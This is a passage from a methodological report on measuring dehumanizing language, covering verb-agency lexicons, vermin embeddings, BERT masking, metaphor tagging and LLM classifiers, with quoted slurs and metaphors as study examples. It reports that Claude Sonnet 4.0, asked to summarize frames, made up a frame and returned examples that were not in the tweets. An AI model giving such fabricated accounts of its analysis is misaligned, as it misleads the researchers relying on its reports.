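| "Police attacked gay protesters." | not counted: the police are the subject |
| "They sued the city." | not counted: the subject has no group label |

Two of the four counted subjects have high agency, so the score is 50%. The program skipped the sentence where people had the least control and the one where they took the most initiative. It also counted a sympathetic sentence about teenagers as low-agency.

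A score of 50% would be low, because a group paired with verbs drawn at random from the lexicon would score about 78%. A score is meaningful only when compared with that of another group or period. Passive sentences also need special handling, because the lexicon's scores apply to the person who does the action. In "Gay protesters were attacked", a program that ignored the passive voice would wrongly give the protesters the high agency score of "attack".

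### "Gay" and "homosexual" in the *New York Times*

Mendelsohn and colleagues applied the method to 93,977 paragraphs from 1986 to 2015 that contained an LGBTQ term. They left out sections such as arts and film reviews but kept opinion pieces and quotations, because they wanted to measure the newspaper as an institution, not just its reporters. For comparison, they scored "American" and "Americans".

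"Homosexual" appeared with less agency than "gay", and LGBTQ labels appeared with less than "American". Agency fell for every label over the 30 years, with the share of high-agency verbs dropping by about 0.8 percentage points a year for "homosexual", 0.4 for "gay" and 0.15 for all LGBTQ terms together. The combined share may have fallen more slowly because newer labels entered the newspaper and "homosexual" became less common. In the last 15 years, only "homosexual" still showed a significant decline, but by then there was little text containing the word to measure. In 2014, it appeared in 208 paragraphs, compared with 3,669 for "gay".

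The researchers' second measure gave a different trend. It used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words so that a program can compute how close they are in meaning. For each year, the program found the 500 words closest to a group label and averaged their dominance scores. The scores came from a lexicon that rates 20,000 words from 0 to 1, with "powerful" and "leadership" near the top and "frail" and "penniless" near the bottom.

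"Gay" again scored higher than "homosexual". But by this measure the scores for "gay" and for LGBTQ terms as a whole rose over the 30 years, and the score for "homosexual" did not change significantly. So this method suggests that the newspaper came to portray gay people with more agency, while the other suggests less.

The verb lexicon covers only sentences in which the group is the subject, while the embeddings reflect all the words that tend to appear in similar contexts. The embedding method also measures dominance, which is closer to power over others than to control over oneself. In 1993, for example, the neighbours of "homosexual" had their highest average dominance because of words such as "forces", "military", "enforce" and "troops". The newspaper was covering the argument over whether gay people could serve openly in the armed forces. These words described the army, which was deciding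 what gay people could do.

Human judgments didn't support the dominance measure either. The researchers selected 120 paragraphs, half of which the measure ranked as the most dehumanizing and half as the least. For each one, they asked three workers how far the writer, or someone in the text, thought gay people could control their own actions and decisions. The answers for the two halves did not differ significantly (p = 0.19). The study's three other embedding measures, including one for associations with vermin, all passed the same kind of check.

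The measure badly misranked a paragraph in which a Mr. Freeman recalls learning that "it was possible to be black and gay". It placed the paragraph among those that most deny agency, although he says nothing about anyone's ability to decide.

The way the researchers scored paragraphs may have contributed. They added up the dominance scores of any words on the list of 500 neighbours, then divided by the total number of words in the paragraph, including those not on the list. Suppose "activist" (0.877) and "repressed" (0.311) are both on the list. A 20-word paragraph that uses "activist" once scores 0.877 / 20, or 0.044. One that uses "repressed" three times scores 0.933 / 20, or 0.047, so it seems to grant more agency. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the researchers scored paragraphs for positive and negative words the same way, and readers agreed with those rankings.

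Both methods scored "homosexual" lower than "gay", so that finding is more secure than either trend. It still doesn't show that the journalists thought less of the people they called homosexual. The two words appeared in different stories, and "gay" had neighbours such as "activist" and "advocacy", which come from coverage of political campaigns.

### "Homosexual relationships violate Jewish law"

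The verb method also made mistakes. Mendelsohn and colleagues found several among the high-agency cases they checked, but none among the low-agency ones. One was a 1996 sentence reporting the position of Orthodox rabbinical groups that "homosexual relationships violate Jewish law". The program counted it as giving gay people high agency because "homosexual" is in the subject and "violate" is a high-agency verb.

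The subject of the sentence is relationships, which can't decide anything. The program looked for a group label anywhere in the subject because it had to catch "gay men" and "gay couples". Checking whether the main noun refers to people would fix the error here, but the program would then need a list of such nouns and a rule for phrases like "gay rights group".

The lexicon also has only one label for the verb "violate", which is a problem because the verb has two senses. It describes an action when a burglar violates a law, but only a conflict with the law when a relationship does.

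Repairing the grammar still wouldn't make the score informative. If the sentence had read "homosexuals violate Jewish law", the program would have correctly identified people doing something, but their action would be breaking a rule. The researchers point out that the article gave them no part in the debate about that rule. A high score can therefore come from an accusation. This error raises the score for "homosexual", however, so it can't explain why that word scored lower than "gay".

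### When propaganda attributes more agency

Accusations matter even more in propaganda. *Dehumanization and mass violence* (Landry, Orr and Mere, 2022) counted mental-state words in Nazi propaganda to test two views. If denying that victims have minds makes it easier to kill them, such words should become rarer before a genocide. If killers instead attack people because they believe their victims have evil intentions, there should be no such decline.

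The researchers extracted the passages about Jews, 57,011 words in all, from English translations of 140 pieces of propaganda published between November 1927 and April 1945. They counted words from a dictionary of 326 terms, some for agency (such as "plan" and "think") and some for experience (such as "hurt" and "enjoy"). They dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941 and compared the text from before and after that date.

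Before July 1941, experience words became rarer by about 0.004 percentage points a month, or roughly two-thirds of a percentage point over nearly 14 years. Agency words showed no significant trend. After July 1941, agency words became more common, with an immediate rise of 0.47 percentage points, and experience words did not change significantly.

Landry and colleagues interpret the rise as demonization, in which propagandists portray people as capable planners with a subhuman moral character. The changes in particular words fit this reading, as "plans", "goal", "evil" and "infernal" became more frequent, and "love" and "benevolent" less so. The researchers suggest that blaming the victims may have helped to reassure the men who were shooting civilians, and that propagandists paid more attention to a supposed enemy's plans as the war went badly. The second suggestion fits experiments by Waytz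 and Young in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014), in which people focused more on a group's agency, and less on its feelings, when they wanted to deal with it effectively than when they wanted to connect with it.

The evidence that this rise was specific to Jews is weak, though. In comparison passages from the same propaganda that weren't about Jews, agency words rose almost exactly as much after July 1941, by 0.45 percentage points. Afterwards, the trend in agency words turned downward in the comparison passages and slightly upward in the passages about Jews, but the upward turn just missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). The earlier fall in experience words is better supported, because experience words were becoming more common in the comparison passages over the same years.

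The dictionary used for the word counts classes "evil" and "infernal" as agency words, so plain vilification raises the agency score. Counting words also doesn't show whose "hatred" a passage describes. The researchers call their results suggestive and acknowledge several other limits. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and the gaps were worse before the Holocaust than after it began. One person selected the passages, and many of the effects were small.

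Other research doesn't settle whether people see wrongdoers as having more or less agency. Across six studies in *The Agency of Harmful Agents*, Rotman found that participants attributed less agency to people who did harm than to neutral or kind people. This is the opposite of the demonization account, although the participants, unlike propagandists, weren't trying to make an enemy look dangerous.

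Even without a rise, the passages include agency words such as "plans", and Nazi propaganda often portrayed Jews as cunning while likening them to disease. A detector that searched only for descriptions of people as passive and helpless would therefore miss some notorious dehumanizing language. A sentence that credits a group with a brilliant plot doesn't deny their agency, but it may still dehumanize them in another way, such as by describing them as incapable of pity.

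### Accurate reports about people with little control

The opposite problem arises when a text gives people little agency because they had little. In 2005 the *Times* reported, citing activists in Nigeria, that gay men and lesbians there "face harassment" and arrest. Mendelsohn and colleagues list this as a low-agency example, and the label is correct because the people in the sentence weren't in control of what happened. But the report doesn't dehumanize them, and leaving it out of the newspaper probably wouldn't have served them better.

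Compare two invented sentences:

- "Police held the migrants for nine days and wouldn't let them call a lawyer."
- "The migrants wouldn't know what to do with a lawyer."

The sentence about the police says what someone did to the migrants and implies that they wanted to make a call, which takes a decision. The other sentence describes what the migrants are like, and implies that they would be just as helpless if nobody were holding them. A writer denies people agency by saying or implying that they lack an ability. Reporting that someone or something prevented them from using it does not deny their agency.

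A practical test is to imagine removing the obstacle and ask whether the people in the text would then make their own decisions. In the police sentence, they presumably would once the police unlocked the door. In "They'd only wander about until someone told them where to go", the people would still depend on someone else to decide for them, even with the door unlocked.

Some people do lack the ability to make decisions. A doctor who writes that an unconscious patient can't make decisions is accurately describing one person's condition, and so is a parent who says the same of a toddler. Nussbaum's account allows for such cases, since she accepts that one can treat a person as an object in some respect while still respecting their humanity. The same statement about a nationality or a religion denies agency, because it describes millions of people who plainly can make decisions as unable to.

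Reported speech needs separate treatment. When a journalist accurately reports that a senator thinks some group can't govern itself, the senator is the one denying the group's agency. Mendelsohn and colleagues sorted their test paragraphs by whose views were most prominent: the author's, those of someone quoted, or those of a person or group mentioned. They then asked readers what attitude that party held towards gay people. The gap in readers' answers between the most and least dehumanizing paragraphs was widest for people the article mentioned and narrowest for its author. So much of what their measures detected was probably the newspaper's description of other people's views.

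In *The role of agency and communion in dehumanization*, Formanowicz, Bulska and Shnabel note that studies of how perceived agency relates to dehumanization have produced seemingly contradictory results. They argue that the results depend partly on whether the target group is the victim in the conflict under study. A low agency score may therefore mean something different for a persecuted minority than for a powerful group.

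Accurate reports can still give readers a distorted view of a group. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that constant coverage of harm to a group may affect how readers see its members. Suppose a newspaper runs fifty true stories about migrants whom police detained, rescued or deported, and none about migrants who opened a shop or organized a strike. No sentence in those stories denies anyone's agency, so an annotator reading the stories one at a time should label none of them as dehumanizing. But the share of high-agency verbs across all fifty would be low, which could reasonably lead an editor to review the newspaper's choice of stories.

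## Methods that measure implied comparisons

A keyword search for "rats" can find posts that call people rats, but it misses posts that say people "scurry across the border". Adding "scurry" to the search would also return posts about commuters who are running late. Since 2020, researchers have developed several ways to measure a comparison when the text never names the animal. The earliest gives a group one score for a whole year of newspapers, and later ones work on single sentences, posts and words.

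### The vermin vector

Mendelsohn and colleagues used word embeddings to measure how closely the *New York Times* associated gay people with vermin. They used word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on the words that appear near it. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar embeddings. If a newspaper kept writing that some group scurries, breeds and infests, the group's label would appear near many of the same words as "rats". The two embeddings would become more similar even if no article made the comparison openly.

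The input is a large body of text, in this case a year of the newspaper. The researchers then took four steps:

1. They trained word2vec on the text.
2. They averaged the embeddings of "vermin", "rodent", "rat", "mice", "cockroaches", "termite", "bedbug" and "fleas", along with some of their plurals, giving frequent words more weight. The result represents the idea of vermin.
3. They averaged the forms of the group label, such as "gay" and "gays", in the same way.
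4. They computed the cosine similarity between the two averages.

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if they do and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Real embeddings contain many more than two numbers, but the calculation is the same. Suppose the average embedding of the vermin words is (3, 2). A label at (1, 1) has a cosine similarity to that average of 5 / (√13 × √2), or 0.98, and a label at (−1, 2) has a similarity of 1 / (√13 × √5), or 0.12.

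The output is one number for each label in each year. "Homosexual" was closer to vermin than "gay" was, and "American" was further from vermin than either. Over the 30 years, "gay" moved away from vermin, while "homosexual" showed no significant change. Only three paragraphs in the whole LGBTQ collection mentioned vermin explicitly, and all three criticized the comparison. In one, from 2004, an activist called "the equating of gay men to vermin" appalling. So the measure must have picked up something other than explicit comparisons, although it isn't clear what.

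The human evaluation gives a partial answer. As with the agency measure, the researchers gave workers 120 paragraphs, here the 60 whose own embeddings were closest to vermin and the 60 furthest away. The workers judged the close ones to express a more "vermin-like" view of gay people (p < 0.0001).

This shows that the two ends of the scale differ, but not that they differ specifically in vermin imagery. One of the paragraphs furthest from vermin is a dry report on a Supreme Court hearing about same-sex marriage. Almost any hateful paragraph might seem more vermin-like than that one, even without vermin imagery. Also, the evaluation tested paragraphs, whereas the published trends are about labels.

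The method's main weakness is that two words can appear in similar contexts without anyone comparing the things they name. Articles about disease mention vermin, and in the 1980s such articles also mentioned gay men because of AIDS. Mendelsohn and colleagues think that declining coverage of the epidemic probably explains why LGBTQ labels moved away from their moral disgust measure around 1990. The decline could also have changed how closely the labels were associated with vermin.

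Word2vec also gives each spelling a single embedding, whatever the word means in a particular sentence. The researchers had to leave out "mouse" and "flea" because the newspaper mostly used them in other senses. Each score covers a label over a whole year and doesn't show which sentences produced it, so the method suits historical research but can't help a moderator judge a single post.

### Hiding the group's name

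In *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, Card, Chang and colleagues (2022) wanted a measure that depended on the sentence. They found about 200,000 speeches on immigration among 17 million given in the US Congress between 1880 and 2020. They then used BERT, an early language model trained to guess missing words from the words around them.

The method takes a sentence that mentions immigrants and replaces the mention with a gap, as in "the tendency of ___ to flock together". BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The program adds up the probabilities of all the words in a category, such as animals. If BERT gave "birds" 0.15, "sheep" 0.06, "cattle" 0.04 and every other animal 0 (invented figures), the animal score would be 0.25. The researchers did this for six categories: animals, vermin, disease, floods and tides, cargo, and machines.

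The program removes the group's name before BERT sees the sentence, so the score reflects only what kind of thing the rest of the sentence seems to describe, not what BERT has learned about Mexicans or Chinese people in general. For example, "the herding of these ___ into stockades" scored high for animals. "The dumping of undesirable ___" scored high for cargo. The speaker had voted against the dumping of foreign goods and was promising to vote against this too.

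To check the animal scores, three of the researchers read sentences with gaps and judged whether an animal word could plausibly fill them. They agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59), and their judgments correlated strongly with the logarithm of BERT's probabilities (r = 0.73). BERT's probabilities are therefore a decent substitute for human judgments. But an animal word can fit a gap even when the speaker hasn't compared anyone to an animal. For example, "horses" fits "We have to feed and house ___" as easily as "refugees" does.

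The method would probably catch one of the examples that opened this report and miss another. In "Which is smarter, a dog or a ___?", "cat" is an obvious guess, so the joke should get a high animal score. In "___ are childish in their decision making", the likely guesses are kinds of people, so the animal score should be low even though the sentence contains a trait denial.

Card and colleagues used the scores to compare sets of speeches. Over the last two decades, Republicans' mentions of immigrants scored higher than Democrats', both overall and in most of the six categories. Mentions of Mexican immigrants scored slightly but significantly higher than mentions of European ones, as did mentions of Chinese immigrants around the end of the 19th century. However, the researchers also found that speeches about immigration are far more favourable today than a century ago.

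The comparison uses the average probability in each set, so a sentence that scores 0.5 counts as much as 500 sentences that score 0.001. A few high-scoring sentences could therefore produce a gap between two parties that otherwise talk alike. A high score also does not show whose side the speaker is on, since a senator who describes people being herded into stockades may be protesting against it.

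The method also works only when the text names the group, because it has to hide that name. This is rarely a problem in formal speeches, but people on social media often write things like "they're swarming in again" and expect readers to know who "they" are.

### Tagging metaphors and comparing whole tweets

Mendelsohn and Budak designed a method for tweets that doesn't require a group name. For each of seven source domains (animal, vermin, parasite, water, physical pressure, commodity and war), it computes two scores and adds them.

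The first score comes from a prompted language model, which lists the metaphorical words in a tweet and assigns each to a source domain. A program counts the words for each domain and adjusts for the length of the tweet:

word score = number of metaphors / ln(number of words + 1)

In the researchers' example, the model finds one water metaphor, "flooding", in a six-word tweet. The tweet's water score is 1 / ln 7, or 0.51, and its vermin score is 0.

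They used the logarithm because a tweet with two metaphors seems more metaphorical when it is short, but not in proportion to its length. Dividing by the number of words would give two metaphors a score of 0.25 in an eight-word tweet and 0.05 in a forty-word tweet, a fivefold difference. The formula gives 0.91 and 0.54.

The second score is meant to catch tweets whose overall wording resembles a metaphor even if no single word signals it. The researchers wrote 104 short example sentences, between 8 and 22 for each domain, such as "They flood in" and "There is a swarm of them". A program turns the whole tweet into one embedding and computes its cosine similarity to the average of the examples. The researchers first tried comparing tweets with only the domain's name, but using "water" gave higher scores to tweets about migrants literally crossing the sea.

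To test the method, they built a dataset of 1,600 tweets from 2018 and 2019, with 200 for each source domain and 200 for metaphors of any kind. They recruited 617 people in the US, who each judged a batch of tweets for a single domain. They asked annotators to consider the author's language and ignore the author's stance on immigration. Annotators could answer yes without pointing to a particular word if the tweet reminded them of how people talk about, say, vermin.

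The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32, compared with 0.67 when two members of the research team labelled 80 tweets in a pilot. Mendelsohn and Budak consider the disagreement useful because people differ in which metaphors they notice, so they used the share of annotators who said yes as the label instead of the majority decision. If three of eight annotators see an animal metaphor, the tweet's label is 0.375.

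That is a sensible way to record a judgment on which people differ, but it isn't precise. Each tweet had about eight annotators, so one person's answer moves the label by about 12 percentage points. Alpha may also differ because the crowdworkers saw different metaphors, or because they understood the instructions less well than people working on the project.

The researchers scored their method with ROC-AUC. This is the probability that the program gives a random tweet that counts as metaphorical a higher score than a random tweet that doesn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A program that answers "yes" to everything ties on every pair and gets 0.5, whereas F1 gives it a misleadingly high score.

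In the main analysis, a tweet counts as metaphorical if at least 30% of its annotators thought so. These are the results for GPT-4o, in its August 2024 version, with a prompt that defined metaphor and described each domain:

| Source domain | Tagged words only | Embeddings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.868 | 0.669 | 0.890 |
| Parasite | 0.744 | 0.601 | 0.795 |
| Animal | 0.682 | 0.738 | 0.812 |
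| Vermin | 0.547 | 0.697 | 0.705 |
| All seven | 0.684 | 0.625 | 0.731 |

Adding embeddings raised the overall score from 0.684 to 0.731, which means the method ranked about 73 of 100 pairs correctly instead of 68. The gain probably comes largely from tweets in which GPT-4o tagged nothing. Those tweets all tie at zero on the word score, and the embeddings break the ties.

The vermin row matters most for implied dehumanization, and its results are poor. GPT-4o's tagged words scored barely better than guessing, and nearly all of the combined score came from the embeddings. For water, where the metaphors are familiar words like "flood" and "wave", the tagged words scored well without the embeddings.

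The overall gain is less certain when measured by rank correlation, which compares the complete order of the tweets with their order by annotators' shares instead of dividing them into two classes. On that measure, adding embeddings lowered GPT-4o's overall result from 0.529 to 0.480, although the difference wasn't significant. Results for animal and vermin metaphors improved on both measures, so embeddings seem worth adding for at least those two domains.

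The method also works best on the easiest cases. With a 70% threshold, where a tweet counts as metaphorical only if most people noticed the metaphor, GPT-4o with embeddings scored 0.847, compared with 0.677 at a 10% threshold. The prompt matters a lot for some models. Llama 3.1 scored 0.661 with a short prompt but 0.512 with the longer one that worked well for GPT-4o. With the longer prompt, Llama 3.1 apparently gave all 200 tweets in the vermin set the same score.

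How the researchers selected tweets also limits the dataset. Metaphors are too rare for a random sample, so the researchers first ran GPT-4-Turbo with the short prompt and used its output to choose tweets. For each domain, four-fifths of the sample came from tweets in which the model had tagged at least one relevant word. Tweets whose comparisons were too subtle for the model to tag could enter only through the remaining fifth. The dataset is therefore a reasonable test of whether a program can sort plausible candidates, but it contains few of the cases that language models are most likely to miss.

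### Sympathy, quotation and criticism

Mendelsohn and Budak then scored 400,000 tweets. Conservative authors had higher scores for all seven source domains, with the largest differences for war and water and the smallest for animals, vermin and parasites. Among liberals, those further to the left used these creature metaphors more than moderates did. Tweets with creature metaphors got more retweets, especially when the author was liberal.

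To find out why, the researchers read the 25 highest-scoring liberal tweets for each domain. Some used a common metaphor, such as a "wave" of immigrants. Others were sympathetic, like one whose author wrote of officials that "they hunt them like animals, they cage them like animals". Some authors condemned politicians for calling immigrants an infestation, quoting or paraphrasing their words. This is counter-speech, which repeats a dehumanizing claim to reject it. Others used the metaphor against an opponent, such as one who likened Melania Trump, herself an immigrant, to a tick.

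This is consistent with the researchers' rules, since they set out to measure language and told annotators to ignore stance. But someone who used the score to find dehumanizing tweets would collect many written by people objecting to dehumanization. Mendelsohn and Budak argue that these people still make the metaphor seem acceptable, whatever they intend, but acknowledge that nobody knows whether repeating a metaphor to attack it has the same effect as simply using it.

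The score can also be high when a metaphor has the wrong target. The physical pressure domain is meant for tweets that describe immigrants as a burden on the country, but one of its highest scores went to the headline "Migrant Caravan Collapses After Pressure From Trump," which describes pressure on the migrants.

### Semantic frames

People with opposite views can use metaphors from the same source domain. One tweet in Mendelsohn and Budak's data warned of "an overwhelming flood" of immigrants, while another suggested that "a high tide raises all boats". Both use water, so a score for water metaphors doesn't distinguish them. In *Not all ANIMALs are equal*, Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann (2026) separate such tweets by adding a second label, the semantic frame.

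A semantic frame is the general kind of situation or thing a word brings to mind. Linguists have catalogued hundreds of frames in the FrameNet database. "Flood" belongs to the frame Filling, which suggests a container that will overflow unless someone stops it, while "tide" belongs to Natural features, which suggests part of the landscape. Words from different source domains can share a frame. "Packs of immigrants" and "loads of immigrants" both present people as a quantity, but the first compares them to animals and the second to physical burdens.

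The method takes as input a word and the sentence it appears in. Otmakhova and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to choose the word's frame from 797 options and its source domain from 99. Another part of the program decides whether the word is metaphorical by checking whether the source domain fits the sentence. For example, it treats "flooded" as literal in a sentence about a river that flooded a town, because water fits that sentence, and as a metaphor in a sentence about immigrants, where water doesn't fit.

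The last step finds the frames that one side uses unusually often. It compares how often a frame occurs (O) with how often it would occur if both sides used it equally (E):

log-likelihood ratio = 2 × Σ O × ln(O / E)

Suppose liberals and conservatives each produced the same number of animal metaphors, and the frame Hunting appeared 30 times among the liberal metaphors and 10 times among the conservative ones. The expected count is 20 for each group. The log-likelihood ratio is 2 × (30 × ln 1.5 + 10 × ln 0.5), or about 10.5. This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level, so Hunting would count as a distinctively liberal frame.

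Otmakhova and colleagues applied this method to the 400,000 immigration tweets. In the animal domain, the frames typical of conservatives were about groups, abundance and animal bodies. Conservatives wrote of a "swarm" of migrants, a "rats nest", immigrants who would "run rampant", and benefits they could "lay their paws on". Liberals' typical frames included Hunting and plain references to animals, as in "Families shouldn't be ripped apart and treated like animals". The researchers conclude that conservatives chose the more colourful and negative parts of the domain, while liberals often portrayed immigrants as passive victims.

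This improves on a single animal score because it distinguishes describing people as swarming from describing them as caged by someone else. It doesn't solve the problem of counter-speech, though. The frame that both sides used most in this domain was Animals, which covers any direct mention of an animal. "They are animals" and "stop treating them like animals" both fall under it, and a reader can't tell from the frame alone which is the insult.

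The results also rest on a small selection of tweets. The researchers kept 544 of 9,845 candidates for the animal domain. They kept a tweet only if their own program agreed with Mendelsohn and Budak's score on the domain, and if the metaphor's target matched a list of terms related to immigration. That list included "ICE", the US immigration enforcement agency, so a tweet that called ICE agents predators could count as an animal metaphor about immigration.

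Such strict filtering keeps out many errors, but it also discards tweets that imply a comparison without a recognizable metaphorical word. Nobody knows how many, because the researchers checked their program's output by hand only on news about climate change, using 416 sentences in which the program had already found a metaphor. Annotators confirmed 94% of them, but the researchers didn't check for metaphors the program had missed.

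### Prompted models on the same tasks

Otmakhova and colleagues also tested whether a general-purpose language model could replace their program. They gave the same tasks to Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.0, both from 2025, without examples:

| Task | Fine-tuned program | Gemini 2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the semantic frame (accuracy) | 0.861 | 0.508 | 0.736 |
| Choosing the source domain (F1) | 0.756 | 0.345 | 0.445 |
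| Finding metaphors in running text (F1) | 0.767 | 0.341 | 0.330 |
| Judging verbs in a small test set (F1) | 0.814 | 0.849 | 0.822 |

Both models beat the program on the small set of verbs, about half of which were metaphorical. They did badly on running text, where random guessing gets an F1 of 0.222. The researchers attribute this to over-prediction, in which the models label too many words metaphorical. That would lower their scores more in running text, where only 22% of the words are metaphors and almost every extra label is wrong.

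Over-prediction can't be the whole explanation, however. Gemini's precision on running text was 0.30 and its recall was 0.39, so it flagged about 1.3 words for every true metaphor but still missed most of the true ones. Claude's precision was 0.37 and its recall was 0.30, so it flagged fewer words than the human annotators had, and most of the words it flagged were not ones they had marked.

The comparison also favours the fine-tuned program, which was trained on thousands of sentences labelled under the same rules as the test. Those rules count metaphors in every part of speech, including faded ones that most readers would never notice, and a model given no examples may not count these. Low scores on this test therefore don't show that the models would miss "infest" in a post about immigrants, and newer models may do better.

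A further experiment gives more reason to worry about leaving the whole analysis to a chatbot. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 the list of frames and two sets of tweets, one liberal and one conservative, and asked for the most prominent frames on each side. For the animal tweets, it made up a frame called "Dehumanization". It also assigned the word "flood" to more than one frame. The researchers then asked for water metaphors in tweets chosen because they were unlikely to contain any. Claude returned nearly the same frames as before, with examples that either had no water metaphor or did not appear in the tweets.

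The answers were plausible because people often describe immigration as a flood, and a researcher who read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it. Otmakhova and colleagues suspect that the model drew on what it had learned in training about such metaphors and then looked for examples to match.

Leto, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types*, used a language model for narrower tasks. Their program uses grammar to pair each verb with a noun, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, classifies the verb as metaphorical or not. The model then writes out what each metaphor implies, and another program groups metaphors with similar implications, so researchers don't have to list source domains in advance. On Mendelsohn and Budak's 1,600 tweets, the method grouped "drain", "sapping" and "sucking the country dry" together, which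 the researchers recognized as the familiar metaphor of immigrants as parasites.

Qwen's judgments were much less reliable on these tweets than on a standard metaphor dataset, where its F1 was 81.6%. An expert labelled 50 pairs that Qwen had classified as metaphorical and 50 that it had classified as literal, without seeing its answers. Against the expert's labels, Qwen's F1 was 64.2%. Because the sample was split evenly, this figure implies that the expert agreed with 34 of Qwen's 50 metaphorical labels and found 22 metaphors among the 50 pairs it had labelled literal.

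The model also misidentified the targets of some metaphors. For tweets hostile to immigration, it often gave the target as "Anti-Immigration Stance", which is the tweet writer's opinion, instead of the people or thing that the noun named.

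## What language models caught and missed when tested

Someone can check whether a particular post dehumanizes people by asking a chatbot instead of using metaphor scores. Saffari and colleagues tested how well this works on the hate-speech dataset from Vidgen and colleagues, which has about 41,000 entries meant to be hard for classifiers. Of these, 906 are labeled as dehumanization.

The researchers built two test sets. The mixed set combines the 906 dehumanizing entries with 906 random ones, 492 of which aren't hateful. The other-hate set combines the same 906 with hateful entries of other kinds: 652 of derogation, 209 of animosity (the dataset's term for implicit or subtle abuse), 36 threats and 9 expressions of support for hateful people or causes. The other-hate set is harder because a program can't do well on it just by detecting hostility.

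They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) and two small open models, Mistral 7B (version 0.2, from 2023) and Qwen2.5 7B (from 2024). Each model received every text with three different prompts:

- The zero-shot prompt asked which groups the text targets and whether its author dehumanizes each one, yes or no.
- The few-shot prompt gave five examples of dehumanization and asked for a label of "blatant", "subtle" or "none" for each group.
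- The explanation prompt was the same, but also asked for a short reason for each label.

None of the prompts defined dehumanization. A text counted as flagged if the model flagged any group in it. For the two prompts with examples, the researchers scored the answers twice, once counting only "blatant" as a yes and once counting "subtle" too.

### Scores close to always saying yes

Claude had the best results. On the mixed set, its F1 reached 85.8% and its accuracy 84.6%, with the explanation prompt and only "blatant" counted. Against other hate, its best F1 was 81.0%, with the few-shot prompt. Here are the F1 scores on the other-hate set, with accuracy in brackets:

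| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot, blatant only | Few-shot, blatant or subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8 (54.2) | 81.0 (78.4) | 68.0 (53.9) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.7 (55.2) | 68.3 (68.4) | 68.6 (56.5) |
| Mistral 7B | 67.9 (57.8) | 55.3 (54.2) | 62.3 (54.6) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.7 (49.5) | 49.5 (49.2) | 64.0 (50.3) |
| Always yes | 66.7 (50.0) | 66.7 (50.0) | 66.7 (50.0) |

Including those from the explanation prompt, nine of these 20 scores lie between 66.7% and 68.6%. In eight of those nine cases, accuracy was between 53% and 58%, so the model did little better than a program that flags everything. The exception is Qwen with "blatant only", which is clearly a better classifier than Qwen with "blatant or subtle" because its accuracy is 12 points higher and its F1 is only slightly lower.

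Claude's gain in the table with five examples depended on giving it a second category, "subtle", for weaker cases and then ignoring that category. When the researchers counted the "subtle" answers as well, its accuracy fell back to 53.9%, about where it had been without examples. Nobody tested the three labels without examples, so we can't tell how much the examples themselves contributed.

Changing the examples lowered Claude's accuracy on the other-hate set from 78.4% to 71.5%. Four of the original five examples describe people as insects, animals or subhuman, or place them in a monkey house. The second set of five included a text that calls migrants "invaders" without mentioning animals. Judging by its published scores, Claude found slightly more of the dehumanizing texts with the second set (861 instead of 833) but raised many more false alarms (472 instead of 318). The broader examples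 may have led it to apply a broader definition of dehumanization.

### A probable error in the GPT results

GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy was between 48.8% and 50.3% in every configuration, including on the mixed set, where more than half of the other texts aren't hateful. It's strange that it did worse than Mistral, a much older model.

The published F1 and accuracy are enough to work out how many texts of each kind a model flagged, because each half of a test set has 906 texts. The two test sets share the same 906 dehumanizing texts, and the researchers set the models to answer as consistently as possible, so a model should flag the same number of them in both tests. With the zero-shot prompt, Claude flagged 874 and 875, Mistral 809 both times, and Qwen 816 and 814. GPT flagged 638 in one test and 737 in the other.

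GPT also flagged about 70% of both halves of the mixed set and about 82% of both halves of the other-hate set. This would happen if a program had matched GPT's answers to the wrong texts, because shuffled answers would give the two halves of each set similar flag rates, and the set where every text is hateful would still have more flags.

The published numbers can't prove that this happened, but a further experiment makes it more plausible. Saffari and colleagues gave Claude and GPT the other-hate set again and asked them to label each example as one of the five kinds of hate or as "not hate". This time GPT had a precision of 89% and a recall of 55%, apparently for dehumanization, though the paper doesn't specify the category. A model that couldn't distinguish dehumanization from other hate would have had a precision of about 50%. GPT's scores in the main test are therefore poor evidence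 of what it can do.

### Word lists did worse

The researchers also adapted the four measures that Mendelsohn and colleagues had used on newspapers. On the mixed set, F1 was 5.5% for negative evaluation, 18.0% for denial of agency, 53.1% for moral disgust and 52.4% for vermin metaphors. Accuracy was between 48% and 54% for all four. The baseline that requires all four signs at once had an F1 of 0.7%. It flagged only three of the 1,812 texts, all of them dehumanizing.

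The denial-of-agency baseline flags a text when low-agency verbs such as "suffer" and "obey" dominate it. It flagged 103 of the dehumanizing texts and 135 of the others, which is worse than chance. A short post may contain none of these verbs. The baseline would probably miss "[TARGETS] are childish in their decision making", because the adjective is what denies agency.

This baseline's F1 of 18% shows that low-agency verbs are a poor sign of dehumanization in general. Someone who calls a group rats, for example, may portray its members as very active. The score doesn't measure how well the baseline finds texts that deny agency, because the dataset doesn't record which texts those are. It is also weaker evidence about the original newspaper measures, which Mendelsohn and colleagues designed for large collections of text.

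A trained classifier did no better, identifying 31 of the 906 dehumanizing texts. Bianchi and colleagues built it in 2022 to recognize eight kinds of uncivil language. It has no label for dehumanization, so Saffari and colleagues used its "hostility" label, which is supposed to include dehumanizing language.

### False alarms outnumbered misses

Claude's best result against other hate had many more false alarms than misses. The researchers report that it wrongly flagged 283 texts of derogation, 18 of animosity and 17 threats, for a total of 318. It therefore classified 588 of the 906 other hateful texts correctly. An accuracy of 78.42% on 1,812 texts means 1,421 correct answers, so the remaining 833 must be dehumanizing texts that it found. It missed 73. These counts reproduce the published F1:

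- precision = 833 / (833 + 318) = 72.4%
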